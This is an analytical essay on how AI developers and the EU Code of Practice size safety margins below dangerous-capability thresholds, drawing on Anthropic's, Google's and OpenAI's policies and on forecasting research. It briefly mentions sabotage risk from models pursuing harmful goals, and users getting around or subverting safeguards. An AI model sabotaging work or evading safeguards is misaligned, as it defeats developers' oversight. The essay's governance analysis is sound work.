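OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published 11 days later, gives an idea of the delays and extra computing involved. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run and many of the Astra workloads were still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. Not all of this was due to the precautionary rule, because OpenAI was also responding to a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved in that incident.

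The Astra case shows that overall judgement can be faster than setting separate allowances. OpenAI acted on preliminary results, before it could have run the experiments needed to size four allowances. But someone must still choose a margin under the precautionary rule, by deciding how much evidence it takes to rule a threshold out. Suppose two developers each think there is a 10% chance that their model has crossed a threshold. One considers this low enough to rule it out and releases the model as usual, while the other applies stronger safeguards. Both can say they followed the rule. OpenAI did not say in its announcement about Astra what probability would have counted as ruling out Critical capability.

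The rule is also easier to follow when the safeguards are ready, because the more burdensome a precaution is, the more tempting it is to decide that the evidence rules out the model having reached the threshold. Anthropic had published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it activated them. OpenAI had to stop work because many of its research systems did not meet the new requirements.

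Anthropic took a middle course with its AI research threshold in February 2026. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as its policy then defined it. But Anthropic (2026) wrote that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence, and that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain the main risks of the model pursuing harmful goals and how it had reduced them. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic still relied on a subjective judgement about the threshold, but publishing the report meant that an error in that judgement would matter less.

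### Can anyone check the judgement?

Critics can object that outsiders cannot check an overall judgement. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises a proposal to halt a company's development until outside auditors find its safety case convincing. Westover expects safety cases to rest on "unprincipled judgements" and thinks that, given the pressure to continue AI progress, companies would keep taking dangerous risks, but now with a stamp of approval. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

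A margin set by overall judgement usually requires the simpler argument that the model is not yet capable enough to be dangerous. Westover's objection is therefore stronger when a model is near the threshold than when it is far below it. Near the threshold, the evidence is harder to interpret and a decision to act places a greater burden on the company.

Independent review is the remedy developers use most. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In its training guidelines, OpenAI promises auditors enough access to verify a safety case. An outside reviewer can expose a weak argument but usually cannot overrule the company. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling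 Officer can go ahead even if a reviewer disagrees. Anthropic also plans a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right.

Review inside a company works only if employees feel free to disagree. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They are parties to the dispute and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. If they are right about their colleagues' fear, an employee asked to write a dissent report may hold back.

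Reviewers can also make separate estimates before they discuss a model. If three people privately put the model 5, 15 and 25 points below the threshold, the differences show how uncertain they are. If the most senior person speaks first and says 25, the others may raise their estimates, and the group may settle too confidently on 20. Anthropic's procedure for Risk Reports does not include separate estimates. OpenAI's dissent report comes closest, but its author writes the independent assessment after the team has finished its safety case, which may already have influenced the author.

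A developer could learn over time whose judgement to trust by scoring its experts' forecasts. It could ask each expert for the probability that outside testers will raise a model's test score by more than 10 points within six months. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An expert who says 10% gets 0.01 if the testers fail and 0.81 if they succeed, while one who says 40% gets 0.16 or 0.36. One forecast is weak evidence, but the developer could use several dozen to identify an expert who is regularly overconfident.

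No developer appears to publish such scores for its decisions about thresholds. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to include a review of whether certain past decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable given new information. This is less demanding than a scored forecast, because the company judges its own decisions and has no earlier probability to compare with what happened.

A developer can also write down in advance what would change its decision. The developer of the model that scored 62 might say that its decision lapses after three months, or as soon as anyone gets the model to score 70. OpenAI's training guidelines include firm conditions of this kind. A training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must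 start a prepared plan to pause all affected runs.

The conditions at Anthropic and Google leave more room for interpretation. Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the company decides what counts as significant. Google's condition for adjusting its alert thresholds is that its safety buffer is no longer adequate, and outsiders cannot check this without knowing the buffer's size.

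## What have AI companies and the EU tried so far?

No major AI developer appears to have published a safety margin made up of separately sized allowances. Anthropic came closest in 2023, with a numerical buffer and a separate provision for improvements made after training, but it dropped both figures a year later. Google and OpenAI give reasons for acting early without saying how early. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires a safety margin and lists what developers must consider in setting it, but lets them choose its size and whether to divide it into separate allowances.

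### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. To avoid training past a threshold by accident, Anthropic designed its tests to trigger at abilities slightly below those it considered dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute and committed to testing after every fourfold increase, so that training could safely continue during testing. It also committed to testing every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools.

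Suppose a model falls just short of triggering the tests, about six times below the threshold in effective compute. Its effective compute could grow fourfold by the next test, leaving a factor of only 1.5 (6 divided by 4) to cover training that continues during the test and any error in the test. The single sixfold margin was therefore roughly split, with most of it reserved for capability growth between tests, although Anthropic did not present it that way.

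Anthropic dealt with post-training improvements separately, in its definition of the threshold. A model counted as ASL-3 if it could do something dangerous immediately or after further work, such as fine-tuning or building better tools, that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. This works like an allowance for elicitation shortfall, but Anthropic sized it by the cost of the extra work, not the ability it would add. Inexpensive work can add a lot of ability. The review cited in the *International AI Safety Report* found techniques that improved models as much as about five times more pre-training compute would, but generally used less than 1% of the pre-training compute.

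The 1% provision also covered only the best techniques Anthropic knew of at the time. A technique invented after the test and worth a fivefold increase would use up most of the sixfold buffer. Anthropic acknowledged that future post-training improvements were hard to estimate and suggested that they might require a larger buffer at higher safety levels.

To use the buffer, Anthropic had to turn a multiple of compute into a test score. For autonomous capabilities, it planned to use tasks that should each take a human expert two to eight hours. Its policy gave five examples, such as adding a feature to a web program. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the test triggered if the model passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic described 50% as a conservative figure that implemented the safety buffer.

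However, the policy also used 50% to define the dangerous capability, so the alert level and the threshold were the same score. The caution came from other choices. The tasks were easier than full autonomous replication, in which a model gathers resources and keeps itself running without human help. The pass rule was lenient because a model needed only one success in ten tries, so one that succeeds on 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of passing a task. Testers could spend roughly $1,000 on each attempt, and more if they knew of efficiency improvements that they had not yet put in place. Anthropic did not show that these choices together amounted to a sixfold buffer, so much of the margin was still implicit.

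Setting the buffer at sixfold let Anthropic write rules for when it turned out to be the wrong size. If a test triggered before the next level's safeguards were ready, the company would pause training and investigate. If it found that the buffer was larger than sixfold and the model was not close to dangerous, it would design new tests and update the policy before resuming. If the model had already passed the threshold, it would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them. If a released model turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. To apply the first of these rules, though, the company needed a way to measure the buffer.

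### Why Anthropic dropped its figures

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one unnamed domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It said its techniques could not give confident predictions about the buffer, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it accepted that it might later need numerical predictions.

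Anthropic also disclosed that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It believed there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated the model. An internal report recorded the gaps, but the policy had no rule for enlarging the buffer because of them. If the policy had included a separate allowance for elicitation shortfall, Anthropic would at least have had to decide whether that allowance was still large enough.

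Anthropic replaced the policy the same day with version 2.0, which removed the sixfold buffer and the 1% figure. Anthropic explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It called a precise buffer an aspirational goal and wrote that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions" about the buffer's size. It also stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, because these could miss new risks or be too cautious, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

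This is the most direct evidence from AI that a numerical margin can be hard to apply. It is weaker evidence against separate allowances, because the number Anthropic abandoned was a single total. Splitting it into four amounts of effective compute would have required four difficult estimates instead of one. But the experiments with repeated runs and larger token budgets show that a developer can measure statistical error and some of the elicitation shortfall directly in test points, without converting them into compute.

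Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy kept the fourfold trigger for a full assessment but extended the time limit from three months to six. The company had found that the shorter interval led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. Anthropic measured post-training improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. The officer in charge of the policy could order an assessment earlier. If a model was only just below a threshold, the officer could restrict further training to less than a fourfold increase.

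A full assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic included some headroom in case a customer modified the model through its fine-tuning service, or somebody stole the model in the months after testing. Its staff also informally forecast how far elicitation techniques would improve and how well the model would do on the same tasks in the next round of tests. The policy gave several reasons for a margin but didn't specify how much margin each required. It also excluded surprising advances, which a reserve is meant to cover.

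The same document contains a figure that could have helped to size an allowance. In a note about the pace of AI research, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements were worth a threefold increase in effective compute each year, or a factor of about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. The table shows how much a model could gain if it grew fourfold and also received all the enhancements from the period before the next test.

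| Longest time between tests | Growth from training | Post-training enhancements | Combined gain | Within a sixfold buffer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 4 | 1.3 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Six months | 4 | 1.7 | 6.9 | No |

Anthropic did not make this calculation. The threefold estimate was informal, and a model would rarely reach both limits at once. Still, the example shows that with separate allowances, a developer that doubles the time between tests can see which one has to grow and by roughly how much. With a single buffer, the developer could more easily change the schedule without noticing that the margin has become too small.

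Anthropic then made two minor revisions in 2025. Version 2.1, in March, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and divided the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. Version 2.2, in May, changed which insiders the security measures had to stop. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger, the six-month limit, the headroom and the informal forecasts, as well as version 2.0's precautionary rule, which it followed when it released Claude Opus 4.

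### Strong arguments instead of a buffer

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, has no buffer, headroom requirement or fixed increase in compute that triggers a test. It calls for a strong argument about the remaining risk instead, because Anthropic could not yet specify which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had also found lists of required safeguards too rigid for future levels of capability.

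Anthropic rewrote the policy mainly because of competition. Under earlier versions, it had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argued that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It therefore separated the measures it planned to take on its own from those it recommended for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It still promised to delay development where necessary if it had a clear lead, or if all its main competitors could make strong safety arguments that it had not yet matched.

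The argument about competition affects what a margin achieves, not how large it should be or whether a developer should divide it. An early warning gives a company time to prepare safeguards, but it offers less protection if the company can go ahead without the safeguards it recommends for everyone.

Zvi Mowshowitz criticised Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), writing that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's fundamental design principle is flexibility. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave a personal defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from hard commitments to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. He said it had also always warned that it might drop key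 commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

Version 2.0, from 2024, supports Karnofsky's second point better than version 1.0, from 2023. In version 2.0, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent measures and posed a serious risk to the world. The exception in version 1.0 was much narrower. Anthropic gave the example of a rogue state whose reckless development would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, and it promised to consult governments before loosening its rules. People who relied on version 1.0 therefore had some reason to expect firmer commitments.

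Changes to a company's policy can also matter outside the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, points out that company safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 appears to be the latest. None of the changes it recorded restored a numerical buffer. It revised the threshold for automated AI research in April and July, and the one for new chemical and biological weapons in May. In July, Anthropic decided that the automated research threshold would not be crossed if AI tools sped up research while other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace the same. It also admitted that the threshold had been difficult to define in practice. After such a change, a developer that had sized its allowances for the old definition would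 have to check them again, because the distance between the model and the threshold would be different.

The July version also allows a Risk Report to describe the company's models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Since six months can pass between reports, a report's information could be about seven months old when the next one appears. Anthropic must publish an additional discussion if it releases a significantly more capable model in the meantime, but smaller improvements could build up without one, and an allowance for capability growth would have to cover them.

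Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one limitation that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. In 2024, the company thought it acceptable not to have a reliable estimate of its buffer, partly because capabilities were improving smoothly.

### What Google and OpenAI specify

Google and OpenAI also began with numerical testing schedules. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, aimed for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The sixfold figure was the interval between tests, unlike Anthropic's sixfold figure, which was a buffer. Google promised an "adequate" buffer to cover the interval but did not give its size. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, called for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled.

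Outsiders can infer a minimum safety margin from a company's published testing interval, even if the company never states its margin. If a company tests only after each sixfold increase, a margin smaller than sixfold could let a model cross the threshold between tests. The interval does not show how much the company has added for measurement error, elicitation shortfall or post-release enhancement.

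In Google's 2026 framework, the alert thresholds leave room mainly for capabilities to grow before the next full assessment. Google also says tests should be conservative partly because they may not bring out everything a model can do, but it does not divide the buffer between growth and this shortfall.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework uses a similar early warning. For its automated tests, OpenAI sets "indicator thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. A score at that level can lead to more demanding tests. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, because tools and elicitation techniques keep improving, and it commits to taking this uncertainty into account. OpenAI doesn't say how far the uncertainty lowers an indicator threshold.

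| Policy | Sources of error or change it names | Stated size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | Growth during training and testing; known post-training techniques | Sixfold effective compute; less than 1% of training cost |
| Anthropic, versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Further training; better elicitation; modification by customers; theft | None |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No fixed list for a margin | None |
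| Google, 2026 | Growth before the next full assessment; stronger elicitation by others | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Better tools and elicitation techniques after testing | None |

The policies are hard to compare even on the sources they name. Anthropic's second policy mentions stolen models as a reason for headroom, while OpenAI's statement about lower bounds could cover improvements by a thief, a customer or OpenAI itself. Two companies could be equally cautious about theft even though only one lists it, and the company with the longer list may not have the larger margin.

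### What the EU requires

The EU's Code of Practice goes further than the company policies by requiring signatories to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code's rules on severe risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. These rules cover the most advanced models, and the lead drafters assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

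Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that does not sign must still comply with the EU's AI Act, but it can show that it complies in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, a signatory defines measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It then applies these tiers with a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk". The margin must account for the limits, changes and uncertainties of the sources of risk, the risk assessments, and the effectiveness of mitigations.

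| What the margin must take into account | Examples in the Code | Matching allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of risk | Capability improvements after the assessment | Post-release enhancement; capability growth |
| Risk assessments | Testers drawing out too little of the model's ability; the accuracy of similar assessments in the past | Elicitation shortfall; measurement error |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | People getting around, switching off or subverting them | None in a margin on capability alone |

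Because of the last row, the Code's margin covers more than a margin on a capability threshold would. A developer might correctly find that a model is dangerous, add a filter to block harmful requests, and then discover that users can get past it. An accurate estimate of the model's ability would not prevent this. A developer that divides its margin under the Code would therefore also need an allowance for safeguards, probably on a different scale. Developers can use test points to measure how close a model is to a dangerous ability, but they would more naturally measure a filter by how often attackers defeat it.

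The reference to past accuracy suggests one way to size an allowance from data. Suppose a developer's last five assessments scored its models an average of 4 points lower than outside testers later did. The developer could use 4 points as the expected part of its allowance for elicitation shortfall and the variation between the five cases as the spread part. Five cases would give only a rough estimate, and a new testing method could make the old record misleading. The Code does not require this calculation, but it would give the developer a better basis for its figure than a guess.

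Measure 7.2 requires each signatory to give a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including "details of the safety margins incorporated", in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. The plural "margins" could mean separate allowances, but it could equally mean one margin for each type of risk, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, because Measure 4.1 applies the margin to each risk that the developer identifies.

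A developer could defend either method under this wording. Separate allowances fit the Code's list of distinct sources of uncertainty and its request for details, because a table could clearly show an amount for each source. An overall judgement fits too, because a developer can take several things into account without giving each one a number. Measure 3.4 also lets developers express risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical", and it would be odd to require exact figures for every part of the margin when the risk estimate itself can be qualitative.

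For example, two companies might each have a threshold of 80 points. The first reports an alert level of 60.5 and gives the size of each allowance, the rule for combining them and a separate estimate for safeguards that fail. The second reports an alert level of 60 and explains in several pages why a 20-point margin covers growth, weak elicitation and failing safeguards together. Both could plausibly claim to meet Measures 4.1 and 7.2. A company that wrote only that it had used an appropriate margin would have a much weaker claim.

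A METR template for company frameworks under the Code lists "appropriate safety margins to account for uncertainty" among the principles for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It doesn't specify how large the margins should be, and companies can adapt the wording. This might be enough for a framework, which needs only a high-level description of the company's methods, but the Model Report requires more detail.

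The Code requires a more specific estimate in Measure 1.1, under which developers must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer could use this forecast to size an allowance for capability growth. If it expected to reach the next tier in four to ten months, a margin based on six months of growth would be too small if progress came at the faster end of the range. But the Code does not require developers to use the forecast when setting the margin.

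Other parts of the Code reduce how much the margin has to cover. Developers must describe the conditions under which their reasons for accepting the risks would no longer hold, and update the Model Report if one of those conditions occurs. They must also update it after material changes to a model, such as further training, new tools or more computing power when it runs. If a developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. For their most capable models, developers must generally send the AI Office an update at least every six months. A developer can therefore make a smaller allowance for its own planned upgrades, but it still needs an allowance for improvements by outsiders, who can act before it reassesses the model.

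The AI Office is better placed than the public to check the margin. Signatories must normally give it the Model Report by the time they release a model, unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. They can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the Office considers them to be acting in good faith, but they must send an interim version that includes the details of the margin. Under Measure 10.2, they publish only summaries, and only where necessary. A company could therefore tell the AI Office the size of its margin while giving the public only a general description.

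The AI Office can settle which method it expects, because the Code requires signatories to interpret the rules in line with any guidance the Office issues. In a statement accompanying the final text, the lead drafters recommended that the Office issue guidance continually as AI develops. They also warned that the Office needed many more technical staff, and supported enlarging its AI safety unit to 100 people. As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have published guidance on how to size or divide a safety margin, and no public enforcement decision appears to have addressed the question.

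Standards could also change without new guidance, because Measure 3.4 requires developers to use risk estimation methods that are at least state of the art. If leading companies began to support their margins with tested, separately sized allowances, the AI Office could argue that a signatory relying on an unexplained overall judgement had fallen behind the state of the art, though it would currently have few examples to cite.

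## Does splitting a margin make it more accurate, or only look more exact?

Splitting a quantity into parts makes an estimate more accurate when people know little about the whole and know the parts better. It often makes the estimate worse when they can already guess the whole fairly well. Researchers found this in experiments on estimating quantities such as the number of car accidents in a year. Nobody appears to have tested it on an AI safety margin, so the case for splitting one depends on whether its allowances resemble the parts that improved estimates elsewhere.

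### Experiments on estimating a whole or its parts

For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. Some participants, chosen at random, estimated each quantity directly. The others estimated components whose product gave the answer. The researchers scored each estimate by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller. A perfect estimate scores 1, and one that is ten times too high or too low scores 10. The table shows the average error ratio for each quantity.

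| Quantity | True value | Estimated whole | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
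| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, and three of those improvements were statistically significant. It increased the error for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large quantities as roughly twentyfold, but they got that figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing one ratio by the other gives a median improvement of about four times.

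Splitting worked badly for the immigration question because its parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. Participants disagreed about each component as much as others disagreed about the final answer, and multiplying the components compounded their errors. Two components that are each 20% too high give a product 44% too high. The wheat question had parts that people found easier than the total, and splitting it cut the error from 46 to 7.

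MacGregor later reviewed this research in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001). MacGregor recommends splitting only when people can estimate the components more accurately, or more confidently, than the target, and also suggests splitting the same problem in several ways and reconciling the answers. For example, a developer could sort possible gains once by who makes them and once by what somebody adds to the model, then compare the two totals.

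In *Divide and Conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked participants for probability distributions instead of single figures, and found that splitting an estimate into components improved neither accuracy nor calibration. (People are well calibrated if, for instance, their 90% ranges contain the truth 90% of the time.) The conditions looked favourable for splitting because, according to MacGregor and Armstrong, the participants received the US population figure and said the components were easier to estimate than the whole. This null result is directly relevant to safety margins, because a margin needs a spread as well as a best guess.

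### Sums and products

Most of these experiments multiplied the estimates of the parts, whereas a margin in test points is a sum. Errors don't compound in a sum, so overestimating every part by 20% makes the total only 20% too high. But a developer that works in effective compute or time horizons multiplies its growth factors, so setting each of two factors 20% too low makes their product 36% too low.

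There is less research on sums. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues that describes two experiments. In one, from 1990, people extended a time series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random component separately. In the other, from 2005, several special events had disturbed a series at once, and forecasters did better when they estimated the effect of each event than when they estimated the combined effect. The second task is closer to setting an AI margin, where a developer estimates what new tools and further training will each add to a model's score.

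Lawrence and colleagues were nevertheless surprised by how few researchers had compared split forecasts with whole ones. They wrote that many proposals for splitting rested on faith, or on the audit trail it leaves. They also cited a warning from Goodwin and Wright that splitting can reduce accuracy if the smaller judgements are less familiar than the overall one, or if making so many of them is tiring. For example, an expert on biological weapons may have a good sense of whether a model is close to being dangerous but very little idea of how many points a better harness would add.

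### When the errors cancel

Splitting a margin can make it more accurate even when nobody learns anything new. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) used a model from psychological testing in which every judgement includes some random error. They derived the random error of a combined estimate from the properties of its component judgements and compared it with the error of a direct estimate.

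Here is an invented example of how the errors can shrink. An expert wants the probability that outsiders will raise a model's score by more than 10 points within six months. The expert thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will publish a much better harness, and that the probability of a rise that large is 40% if this happens and 10% if it does not. The combined probability is 25% (0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10%). If each of the three judgements has an independent random error of about 10 percentage points, the combined error is about 7.7 points, because the formula averages the judgements and some of the errors offset each other.

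*Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* (1996) tested this kind of split in two experiments with graduate business students. The students answered 32 general knowledge questions both directly and through related events, then repeated the questionnaire so that the researchers could measure their consistency. The split judgements were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones, apparently because combining them mathematically reduced random errors.

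Errors in separate allowances accumulate when the allowances are added, because a sum does not average them. If a developer's estimates of four allowances each have an error of about 2 points, and the mistakes are unrelated, the error in their sum is about 4 points. This is error in sizing the margin, and it comes on top of the spread that the margin is meant to cover. Splitting is then more accurate than a direct guess with an error of 5 points. If the mistakes have a correlation above about 0.19, the direct guess is more accurate, and at a correlation of 0.5 the error in the sum reaches 6.3 points.

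Splitting a margin into more parts does not automatically make it more accurate. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyses how many parts to use when forecasting an average outcome, and treats the answer as depending on how informative the split is and how precisely people can estimate each part. Dividing the allowance for elicitation shortfall into prompts, tools and fine-tuning is useful to a developer that has tested all three, but otherwise it replaces one guess with three.

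Splitting a margin into parts does not cancel a bias that all the estimates share. An expert who expects slow AI progress will probably underestimate elicitation shortfall, post-release enhancement and capability growth. The expert could make the same mistake in an overall judgement, but a table of three low figures might look like three independent pieces of evidence that agree.

### Do AI allowances meet the conditions?

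The size of the whole margin is certainly uncertain, but before splitting an estimate, MacGregor and Armstrong also required the target to be an extreme number, which they defined as one with at least seven digits. They reasoned that people lose their feel for very large numbers. A margin of 15 points on a 100-point test has far fewer digits, so by their procedure a developer should estimate it directly. MacGregor's 2001 review also recommends splitting for quantities in an unfamiliar unit, which fits effective compute much better than test points.

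A developer can estimate some allowances better than others. It can measure statistical error and some of the elicitation shortfall, and it can estimate capability growth from past trends. Post-release enhancement depends on what other people will invent, so a guess at this allowance may be no better than a guess at the whole margin.

One poorly estimated part can cause most of the error in the total. If the errors in the four estimates are 1, 2, 2 and 6 points and are unrelated, the error in the sum is about 6.7 points. Eliminating the first three errors would reduce it only to 6. A developer in this position would gain more from spending a month trying to improve its own model with new tools than from refining its confidence intervals.

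Developers can measure some parts of a margin, whereas the participants in these experiments mostly had to guess. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that a forecaster could, in practice, look up the US population instead of guessing it. Similarly, a developer who separates out measurement error can calculate it instead of guessing. The argument that splitting improves accuracy is therefore strongest for measurement error and for elicitation methods the developer has tested, and weak for future inventions.

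### Combining the evidence by rule

A table of allowances also combines evidence by a fixed rule, whereas under a holistic margin people combine it in their heads. Psychologists have compared these two methods for decades, mostly in medicine and mental health. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl considered 136 studies in which experts and formulas made the same kinds of prediction. The formulas were almost always at least as accurate as the experts.

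*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis published in 2000 by Grove and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, substantially worse in 6% to 16%, and about equally well in the rest. The overall pattern was the same regardless of how experienced the experts were.

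This carries over to safety margins only in part. Researchers can usually use data from many earlier patients with known outcomes to build a formula that predicts relapse, for example. No developer has a record of hundreds of models showing which ones turned out to be dangerous. A developer's rule for combining allowances is based on assumptions, and some of the figures put into it are guesses. A rule also leaves out any evidence that has no place in the table.

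The research does support the narrower practice of combining allowances by a rule written down beforehand, because people who adjust a total by feel tend to be inconsistent. Such a rule doesn't ensure that the allowances themselves are accurate. A developer could test that by recording both a split margin and an overall judgement for each model, then checking later which came closer to the extra ability that outside testers found.

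### The charge of false precision

Critics have a fair point about false precision. The half point in the invented alert level of 60.5 used earlier is meaningless, because the choice of combining rule changes the level by far more than that. Such a figure could mislead the developer as well as outside readers.

In an experiment by MacGregor and Armstrong, splitting an estimate into parts made people slightly less overconfident. Participants judged how likely each of their answers was to be within 10% of the truth. Those who estimated the whole expected 38.9% of their answers to be that close, but only 10.9% were. Those who estimated parts expected 32.6% and achieved 9.0%. Working through the parts may have shown them how little they knew, but they were still far too confident, so a developer should probably widen the first range its experts give for any allowance. The experiment did not test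 how readers react to a table of figures.

Leaving out the numbers does not make the underlying estimate more accurate, and it can discard information. Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded the numerical probabilities into broad categories that matched common verbal expressions, including those recommended to intelligence analysts. Accuracy consistently fell, and the best forecasters lost the most. The result is serious evidence against the view, often held about world politics, that exact probabilities are arbitrary.

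Rounding can make forecasts less accurate. If events that a forecaster puts at 5% happen 5% of the time, the expected Brier score is 0.0475. Rounding those forecasts to 15% raises it to 0.0575, which is about 21% worse. Small probabilities are common in safety work, where the difference between 5% and 15% could decide whether a developer releases a model.

Still, the tournament forecasters made many predictions about events with clear outcomes and received scores for them. An engineer who guesses how much future tools will add has had much less practice. The extra digits are informative only if the person making the estimate can tell such close values apart. A developer can check this by the same method, rounding its experts' past forecasts to see whether their scores get worse. If they don't, it has no reason to publish the finer figures.

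Readers can also misread risk estimates expressed in words. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns numerical meanings to terms such as "very likely". The volunteers disagreed widely about what the terms meant and generally took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their interpretations were closer to the panel's when a numerical range appeared beside each term. A 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 24 countries. Developers' verbal risk ratings, such as "very low", are likely to cause similar confusion.

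### Ranges with a stated confidence

These studies support stating each allowance as a range, with the developer's confidence that the true value lies inside it. A short verbal description can go beside the numbers. An entry might read: "Elicitation shortfall: probably small, about 3 points, 80% range 0 to 8, covering harnesses and token limits but not fine-tuning, from tests in October 2026." This is longer than "3 points", but it makes clear that the figure is an estimate, not an exact measurement. Whole points are enough when the range is this wide.

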